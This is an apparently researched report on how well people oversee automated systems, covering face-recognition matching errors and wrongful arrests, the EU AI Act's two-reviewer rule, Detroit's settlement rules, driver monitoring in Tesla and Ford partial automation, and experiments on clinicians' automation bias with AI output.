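An officer who follows the instruction still has to judge whether the candidate looks like the person in the picture. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people do this. Participants saw a passport photo and eight candidates that commercial software had selected from more than a million Australian passport photos. They had 18 seconds to decide which of the eight, if any, was the same person. The person was among the eight in half of the trials.

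| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent. Passport staff with many years in the job did no better than newer colleagues. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent, so a department would probably gain more by testing people and choosing the top scorers than by relying on experience.

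The examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong person less often, the mistake that leads to a wrongful arrest. But there were only seven of them. Training also does not prevent every such mistake. In a theft case, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan chose Robert Williams from hundreds of candidates, and Detroit police wrongly arrested him.

The test was unlike police work in several ways. The two photos of each adult were almost ten years apart on average, and a third of the people pictured were children, whose faces change quickly. A detective has more than 18 seconds, but usually has a worse picture. Matching faces can be hard even in better conditions. *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport officers accepted 14 percent of fraudulent photos when comparing a photo with a person standing in front of them.

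Seeing the software's answer first makes its errors harder to catch. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed students pairs of faces labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved", much as an automatic passport gate reports its result to a border officer. Some of the labels were wrong. Thirty students took part in each of three experiments, and the table shows how much less accurate they were with wrong labels than with right ones.

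| Instruction to participants | Fall when both photos showed the same person | Fall when they showed different people |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 9 points | 8 points |
| Check each pair carefully, because some labels are wrong | 18 points | 22 points |
| The same, after two rounds with no wrong labels | 25 points | 39 points |

The second instruction resembles the one police policies give officers, and it did not stop wrong labels from misleading people. The third experiment is the most worrying for accurate systems, because students who had seen only correct labels for two rounds then missed more of the errors. The 39-point figure is imprecise because each student saw only one mislabelled pair of different people in the final round. The gap between the first two experiments could be due to chance.

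The labels helped when they were right. In the second experiment, students correctly recognised 85 percent of same-person pairs with a correct label and 74 percent of those labelled "unresolved". A provider could try to keep some of this benefit by having the reviewer record a decision before seeing the software's. This is harder with a candidate list, because the software chose everyone on it, but the software could at least hide the scores and shuffle the order. In a 2012 experiment that the newspaper cites, fingerprint examiners were more likely to make false matches with prints at the top of a computer's list.

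### Two reviewers under Article 14(5)

The EU AI Act has a special rule for remote biometric identification, which should cover most police face searches. Article 14(5), as published on the European Commission's page, requires oversight measures to ensure that the deployer does not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

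The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police are therefore not automatically exempt, but a country can exempt them on that ground, even though their mistakes can put someone in jail.

A second reviewer may catch fewer mistakes if she sees the first reviewer's decision. Suppose that each reviewer, working alone, would wrongly confirm 30 percent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), so the second reviewer will catch 70 percent of the first's mistakes. But if she sees the first reviewer's mistaken confirmations and agrees with 80 percent of them, both will confirm 24 percent of false matches (0.3 × 0.8), and she will catch only 20 percent of the mistakes.

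The word "separately" suggests that the reviewers should not simply endorse each other's view, but the Act does not expressly require the provider to hide the first verdict. The provider could keep the verdicts separate by showing neither until both reviewers have recorded theirs. Even then, their errors would not be fully independent, because a close lookalike may fool both of them. Requiring both to confirm a match also means missing more true matches. If each would independently confirm 80 percent of true matches, both would confirm only 64 percent.

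Article 14(5) also requires less than the American policies do, because people must verify the identification but need not find other evidence of the crime. Two careful reviewers would have correctly confirmed that the man in the Miami bank was Jason Vernau, which would have met this requirement without showing that he had committed a crime.

### Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams

Detroit had already tried warnings and extra reviewers. A policy from September 2019 told officers that a match was not a positive identification. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes a police statement saying that, after Williams's arrest in January 2020, the department created a policy with three independent sign-offs. Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, after a false match and a line-up.

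In June 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit, paying him $300,000 and accepting much more detailed rules. US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) includes them in full:

- Police may run searches only on still images, and only when investigating certain violent crimes or serious home invasions.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each lead. Their report must describe any flaws in the picture, and officers must attach it to any request for a warrant.
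- Officers may not make an arrest, or request a warrant, on the basis of a match and a line-up alone. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect. The officer who shows the photos must not know which one is the suspect.
- Two commanding officers must approve an arrest or warrant request in writing.

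These rules fill the main gap in the old instruction by stating that a match plus a line-up is not enough. They also require people other than the detective seeking the arrest to review the evidence. The commanders' approval resembles a hard stop, but no software prevents an arrest without it, so it depends on officers following the procedure. The approval form also includes a tick box for "Witness Statements" as supporting evidence. A hurried commander could accept a line-up identification under that heading, despite the rule against relying on it.

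Enforcement is much stronger than for an ordinary manual. Violations count as major misconduct, and the stated remedy is dismissal. The department must report its searches and any confirmed violations to the Board of Police Commissioners every week. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028, and during that time the department may not propose weakening the new protections. The department also had to audit cases from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a face match, and notify the prosecutor of any that lacked independent evidence.

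There is little evidence yet of the rules' effect. The three known wrongful arrests in Detroit all happened before the settlement, and the ACLU of Florida's list from June 2026 includes no later one there. That is encouraging, but three cases between February 2017 and June 2024 is about 0.4 a year, so there would be a 44 percent chance of none in the following two years even if nothing had changed. New cases may also take years to become public, and limiting searches to serious crimes could reduce mistakes even if officers check matches no more carefully than before.

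The audit can't answer the question, because it covers only arrests and warrants from before the settlement. The weekly reports include the number of searches and leads, but they don't have to include how many wrong leads officers ruled out. The approval forms could be more informative, because commanders must mark each request "approved" or "denied". If commanders never deny a request, either detectives have become very careful or commanders are signing without checking, and someone would have to read the case files to find out which.

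## Driver assistance: from the owner's manual to monitoring the driver

Detroit relies on commanding officers to enforce its rules on face matches, but sensors in a car can check on the driver every few seconds. Carmakers first used the owner's manual to tell drivers to supervise the car, and later added sensors and alerts to make sure they do.

In partial driving automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, often for long stretches, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and take over when the automation fails. A driverless taxi doesn't need anyone inside to supervise it. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are both partial automation. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed, and Full Self-Driving also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes.

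A private driver is not a deployer under the AI Act. She has no employer to train her, set her workload or review her decisions. Driver assistance is therefore useful evidence about instructions and how products enforce them, but weak evidence about organisations' duties.

### What drivers are told

Tesla instructs drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), the company says both of its systems require "fully attentive" drivers.

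The on-screen message required less of drivers, who could comply with it while reading a text. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the alerts in 2020 Model 3 cars. When the car detected no force on the steering wheel, a blue light flashed and the screen read "Apply slight turning force to steering wheel". After up to 15 seconds, the car added a tone, then two. If the driver still didn't respond, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and disabled the steering feature, Autosteer, for the rest of the drive.

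A manual can also omit an important limit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes in 2024 that killed three people (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). In both, a Ford in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow the car for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. In the manual, Ford told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times but did not specifically mention this limit. Still, the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash, so a fuller manual might not have prevented them.

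### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal.

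Investigators had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for less than two seconds in only eight. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for engagement without effectively overseeing the car when they crashed. Before an earlier crash in Williston, Florida, the car had detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes Autopilot was on.

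Crash records cannot show how often people supervise well, and neither can the known wrongful arrests. But NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and found that Autopilot had a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority". If a Tesla driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. Competing systems let the driver steer and then resumed, which makes it easier for drivers to stay involved.

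Some crashes that look like failures of supervision have other causes. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, then hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman.

### The recall and the inquiry into it

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to update their software, after concluding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. According to Teslarati, the update added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or near traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were taking responsibility would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

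The update reached nearly all the recalled cars, and few manuals are likely to be read by so large a share of owners. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars as fixed, or 98.8 percent.

It is less clear whether the update worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry after identifying 20 crashes in updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. A check that drivers can turn off will probably not reach the drivers who need it most.

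In NHTSA's own tests, the update made no difference to when the warnings began if something was covering the cabin camera, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This does not rule out an effect when the camera had a clear view. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

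The 20 crashes are hard to interpret. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the year to August 2023, so 20 in the four months after the recall could suggest an improvement. But the agency does not say how many miles updated cars had driven by then, and it may not have learned of every crash.

By late 2026 NHTSA had apparently not announced the result of this inquiry. It also has two open investigations of Full Self-Driving, one into traffic violations and one into poor visibility. The traffic-violation investigation will also assess whether the system warns drivers adequately, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

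In September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with an obstructed camera, or with drivers in hats or sunglasses. Claims Journal reports that he cited 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos don't establish how common this is, but if they are genuine, monitoring still fails in the most obvious case of a driver not supervising.

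### Who is responsible when the driver looks away

In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. His Tesla went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026).

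The driver had disregarded the instruction to pay attention, but the jury held him only partly responsible. A clear instruction may therefore not be a complete defence for a provider if people predictably ignore it.

Tesla has appealed, so the verdict may not stand. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn it, or at least to cap the punitive damages at about $129 million, three times the compensation. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

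### Names and advertisements that contradict the manual

Drivers learn what a driver-assistance system can do from its name and advertising as well as its manual. NHTSA concluded that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control and may lead drivers to trust the system too much. Other companies more often use words such as "assist" or "team" in their systems' names.

A driver-assistance system can have a cautious name and still be advertised in a way that contradicts its manual. The Altoona Mirror (2026) describes a Ford commercial that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, showed at the agency's meeting. In it, a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed while talking to the children behind her, although Ford's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road.

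In a survey the NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent across three manufacturers. The systems also worked differently, so names and advertising may explain only part of the difference.

Buyers are also suing Tesla over its claims about self-driving. In *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, Law360 reports that the company wants an appeals court to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that nothing shows they all saw the statement at issue. This argument does not address whether the statement was true.

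The provider of a CV-ranking tool could create the same conflict by advertising "a finished shortlist in minutes" while its manual requires an hour of reading for every vacancy. A manager who buys the tool may see only the advertisement and give the recruiter no time for that reading.

### Fourteen drivers and 3,858 alerts

Mueller and colleagues lent Teslas to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them for a month. Each driver had half an hour of instruction in a parked car and an hour of training on the road. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. The cars monitored drivers only by measuring force on the steering wheel and did not yet use the cabin camera for this.

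| Week | Initial alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

(An escalated alert is one that went beyond the silent message. A lockout disabled Autosteer for the rest of the drive.)

Over the month, the rate of initial alerts rose 26 percent and the rate of escalated alerts fell 64 percent. Drivers learned how long they could ignore an alert before it became unpleasant. They spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, then nudged the wheel when the light flashed. Around the initial alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first.

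Quartz quotes David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If drivers learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel, he said, "that's exactly what they'll do". In about 3 percent of alerts, drivers moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands.

The drivers' quick adaptation is also the best evidence that enforcement by a product can work. They changed their behaviour within weeks, so an alert that required real attention might have taught them to be attentive. But the sample is small, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts is weak evidence about drivers in general.

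IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* also describes a companion study of a Volvo system, in which some drivers multitasked more and more as they became comfortable with the system, while others were more distracted from the start. Better automation may make this worse. The NTSB cites research in which drivers multitasked considerably more with a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than with the same company's older one.

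### Watching the eyes instead of the hands

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes comes closer to measuring supervision than a sensor in the steering wheel. But the two Ford drivers' system had such a camera, and it did not keep them attentive.

Ford's software treated a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, and a brief glance at the road reset the count. In the last five seconds before the crash in San Antonio, Texas, the driver alternated between the central screen and the road:

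| Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver watched the road for one of the five seconds in which the car travelled about 167 metres. His glances at the road prevented an alert, but they were too short for him to notice the stationary car.

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera data indicated that the driver was looking towards the windscreen, but an image from two seconds before impact showed what was probably a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position with another driver, the software classified looking at a phone there as looking at the road. The driver in the crash was also travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and was impaired by alcohol. Ford's camera system was not designed to detect impairment.

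Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates car safety, has a stricter test for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within thirty. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The car must also detect a phone held at the top of the steering wheel.

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded the ten-second limit. But a stricter rule might not have saved the other driver's life. The Ford had already alerted its driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and he went back to the screen both times. A system that slowed the car or ended hands-free driving after repeated alerts might have had a better chance of preventing the death.

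### Attention is not the same as safety

These studies measure where drivers look and what they do with their hands, but not how many crashes monitoring prevents. Serious crashes are too rare for a study of 14 drivers to measure any effect on them. *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (Funk, 2026) reports the NTSB's view that hands-free systems are convenient but do not improve safety because people rely on them too much. That view covers the systems as a whole and does not settle how much safety would improve with better monitoring.

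National crash reports cannot fill the gap. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation, about 85 percent of the total, while nine other companies reported fewer than ten each. Much of this difference probably comes from reporting, which can make the company that collects the most data look the most dangerous. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its incidents from data its cars transmitted, whereas Ford learned of one of the two fatal crashes from a post on a message board.

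Even Tesla's crash records are incomplete. NHTSA found that the company mostly receives data from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Without reliable counts of both crashes and miles driven, nobody can properly compare carmakers that monitor drivers with cameras to those that rely on the steering wheel.

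### Should the product enforce supervision?

It seems odd for a provider to rely on a sentence in the manual if it can measure whether people supervise its product. Article 9(5) of the AI Act supports this view by ranking design above information. The 14 Tesla drivers had more instruction than most buyers will get, and their attention still declined. The NTSB also cites "the limited effectiveness of directives and warnings" and prefers designs that keep drivers engaged.

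Tesla measured force on the wheel and Ford measured the direction of the driver's eyes. Neither measured supervision, so a driver could pass either check and still miss a stationary car. Poor measurement might even do harm if people take the absence of an alert to mean that they are paying enough attention. Before relying on such a check, an AI provider should therefore find out whether people who pass it also catch errors.

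False alerts are another objection. At least one hand was already on the wheel in 52 percent of the initial alerts for which Mueller and colleagues could see the driver's hands, and in eight of the nine lockouts they could check. Some of these drivers may have been inattentive anyway, but telling drivers to do what they are already doing risks causing alarm fatigue. Drivers may still accept more enforcement than carmakers fear. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that most owners who had received reminders found them helpful. A slim majority of Autopilot and Super Cruise owners who had experienced a lockout found it irritating, but most respondents said that lockouts would make them feel safer once they knew the purpose.

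Cameras also raise a privacy problem that steering sensors largely avoid. The picture of the Philadelphia driver helped investigators, but an insurer or an employer might want such pictures too. A carmaker can reduce the intrusion by analysing images inside the car and saving only a few seconds around a crash. Similarly, a CV tool that times how long a recruiter reads each application could easily be used to judge her speed, which would push her to read faster.

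Some designs enforce a limit without monitoring the user. Ford's hands-free mode works only on highways the company has approved, so the driver does not have to remember where she may use it. Another option is to let the driver steer alongside the automation. According to research the NTSB cites, this makes lane-keeping less precise but keeps drivers more engaged. A CV tool could similarly leave borderline applicants unranked, so that the recruiter has to assess them.

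The provider of an office tool can also measure oversight more directly than a carmaker can. A carmaker cannot put a stationary vehicle on a motorway to see whether a driver brakes, but the provider of a CV tool can plant strong CVs among the rejections, both in trials and in daily use. A recruiter who clicked through the pile without reading it would fail this test. Recruiters might learn to recognise the planted ones, as the Tesla drivers learned the timing of the alerts, so the provider would need to keep changing the planted CVs.

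## Clinicians told to check AI output

Medical researchers already test human oversight by planting errors in AI output and counting how many the doctors catch. They have done this with breast X-rays, heart sounds, drug doses, diagnoses and replies to patients. The usual instruction for medical AI is that a qualified clinician review the output before acting on it or signing it, and these experiments measure how well that review works.

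### The instruction to review

The Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical makes Transpara, which searches mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer. The software marks suspicious regions and scores each from 1 to 100. In documents the FDA (2024) published when it cleared version 2.1.0, ScreenPoint calls the software "an adjunct tool" that does not replace a physician's own review, and warns against basing decisions solely on its analysis.

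ScreenPoint lets users consult the software before, during or after looking at the images. A radiologist who studies the whole breast before looking at the marks follows this instruction, and one who starts with the marks and glances at the rest could argue that she does too. ScreenPoint would also find it hard to make the software enforce a stricter order, because other companies make the screens on which radiologists see the results.

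Software that drafts replies to patients relies on a similar review. A language model answers the patient's message, and the doctor corrects the draft if necessary before sending it. Most live trials have run inside the inbox of Epic, an electronic records system, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

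| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, not between reading with and without AI, so the gap includes both the help radiologists got from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that clinical systems make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

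A newer study used a real AI system and subtler errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30 percent of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own, they followed 36 percent of the altered ratings.

An AI system can also mislead readers by marking nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten British screening readers on the same 60 cases, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked around these images slightly less. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes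 another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists with AI spent more time on the marked areas and less on the rest of the breast.

False marks did not have the same effect. On 14 cases that the software had wrongly marked, Taib's readers correctly gave the all-clear more often with AI (39 percent) than without it (21 percent). Perhaps a mark gives the reader something specific to examine and dismiss. But the readers may have become less willing to call any case suspicious in the second round, which would explain both results.

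When software misses a cancer, the clinician sees no finding on the screen to question, just as a recruiter doesn't see a CV that software wrongly rejected. Telling clinicians to review the output therefore does little to catch missed cancers unless they are also told to look where the software found nothing.

### Errors in drafted replies

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary-care doctors from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90 percent of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

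According to the medical reference service epocrates, 35 to 45 percent of the doctors, or seven to nine, sent each faulty draft without changing a word. But 13 to 15 doctors missed each error, so between four and eight edited the draft and left the error in. A provider that counts edits as proof of review would have recorded all of these edited drafts as successes.

Good writing may make such errors easier to overlook. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a comparison of ten replies by GPT-3.5, an early language model, with ten by doctors. Healthcare staff rated the model's replies higher for empathy and readability, but their ratings for accuracy did not differ significantly.

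In real clinics, doctors seem to use few of the drafts and to edit nearly all of those they send. In the scoping review, drafts were generally longer than doctors' own replies and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary-care conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

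The frequent editing is some evidence that doctors review the drafts, but they may be changing the tone or length rather than checking the facts. The time figures also suggest that the instruction to check drafts conflicts with the goal of saving time. If checking a draft properly takes as long as writing a reply, the software saves time only for doctors who check less than they should.

### Language models and diagnosis

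*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

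The doctors with the faulty suggestions scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent. The suggestions contained errors in only half of their cases, so the gap between the groups was probably larger on those cases than on average. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, although nobody had told them to. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors with a partly faulty assistant did worse than they would have done alone.

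Doctors can also become more accurate overall with AI and still miss many of its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing an answer from an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

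In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65 percent). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These physicians read the sources, as a careful reviewer should, and doing so may have made the wrong answer more convincing. However, physicians already inclined to switch may have judged the sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

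### Experience and training

Experienced clinicians are usually better at resisting wrong advice than less experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both with and without AI. In Milan, the least experienced pair of radiologists followed 42 percent of the wrong ratings they saw first, and the most experienced pair followed 30 percent.

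Even so, the most experienced radiologists in the 2023 study misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Skills can also fade once clinicians rely on AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) 28.4 percent of the time before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards. Changes in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop, because the study only compared the three months before with the three months after. But a hospital that counts on expert reviewers should make sure they still practise without the software.

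The trial in Pakistan shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether training reduced the bias, because every participant had been trained.

### Warnings, explanations and confidence scores

Warning users that an AI makes mistakes seems to have little effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Students in the face-matching experiments also followed wrong labels after a warning. This evidence weighs against a provider relying on a paragraph about automation bias to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act.

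*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that nearly every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

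A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, and clinicians can quickly check it against the image. In Milan, radiologists followed 36 percent of the AI's wrong ratings without heatmaps and 18 percent with them. But they always used heatmaps last, after seeing the same mammograms in two earlier rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Confidence scores are a common suggestion. Sánchez and the heart-sound study below both favour explicit estimates of uncertainty, but neither tested them. A score also cannot help with an error that the software doesn't display. In Taib's study, the software marked only regions that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a cancer that scored lower was shown with no mark or score.

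### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the software's. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* reports that they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in simple, one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk assessments with 373 participants in which three forcing designs all failed.

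The most direct medical test also found no benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's answer, while the other half saw it from the start. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but lowered its accuracy from 90 percent for the first ten sounds to 60 percent for the next ten, then 50 percent, and finally zero.

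Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In that final block, those who had decided first scored 52 percent and the others 65 percent, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

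The participants who decided first could still hear the difference. As the AI deteriorated, their first answers did not become significantly less accurate, but their final answers did, because they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 percent led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Recording their own ratings first also did little to help the Milan radiologists, who followed 34 percent of the AI's wrong ratings when they did so and 36 percent when they did not.

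It may therefore be better to require a first decision and also stop people from changing it after they see the AI's output. Software could save the clinician's first answer and send any disagreement with the AI to a second clinician, who would not know which answer was the AI's. None of these experiments tested this. The provider of the CV-ranking tool could at least make the recruiter's decision final before the tool shows its scores. Disabling the "accept" button for a few seconds would probably do less, since people would not have to use the time to check the output.

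These designs may also take more time, and clinicians may dislike them. Schlicker and colleagues expect deciding first to lengthen diagnosis, though they think it may preserve skills. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI recommendation with two formats meant to make doctors think for themselves, one offering several options and the other listing only treatments to avoid. Doctors disliked both formats, and 23 of those who saw only treatments to avoid wrote that they would rather know what to do. Doctors who saw only treatments to avoid chose the best treatment 42.9 percent of the time, compared with 56.3 percent for those who received one recommendation.

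### When doctors did catch the errors

Sivaraman and colleagues' study also shows that doctors can improve on poor advice. Its 228 critical-care physicians treated hypothetical patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in cases where the AI performed badly. The doctors chose the best treatment 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent if they had always followed the AI's single recommendation. Many changed a weak recommendation to a better dose close to it. Some wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

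But the same doctors chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.0 percent for doctors without AI, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Doctors without AI chose the best treatment 47.1 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate with a single recommendation.

The most encouraging result comes from a simulated intensive care ward in London with a mannequin as the patient. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, showed 38 doctors six AI recommendations each, two of them unsafe. The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe ones, or 92 percent counting cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

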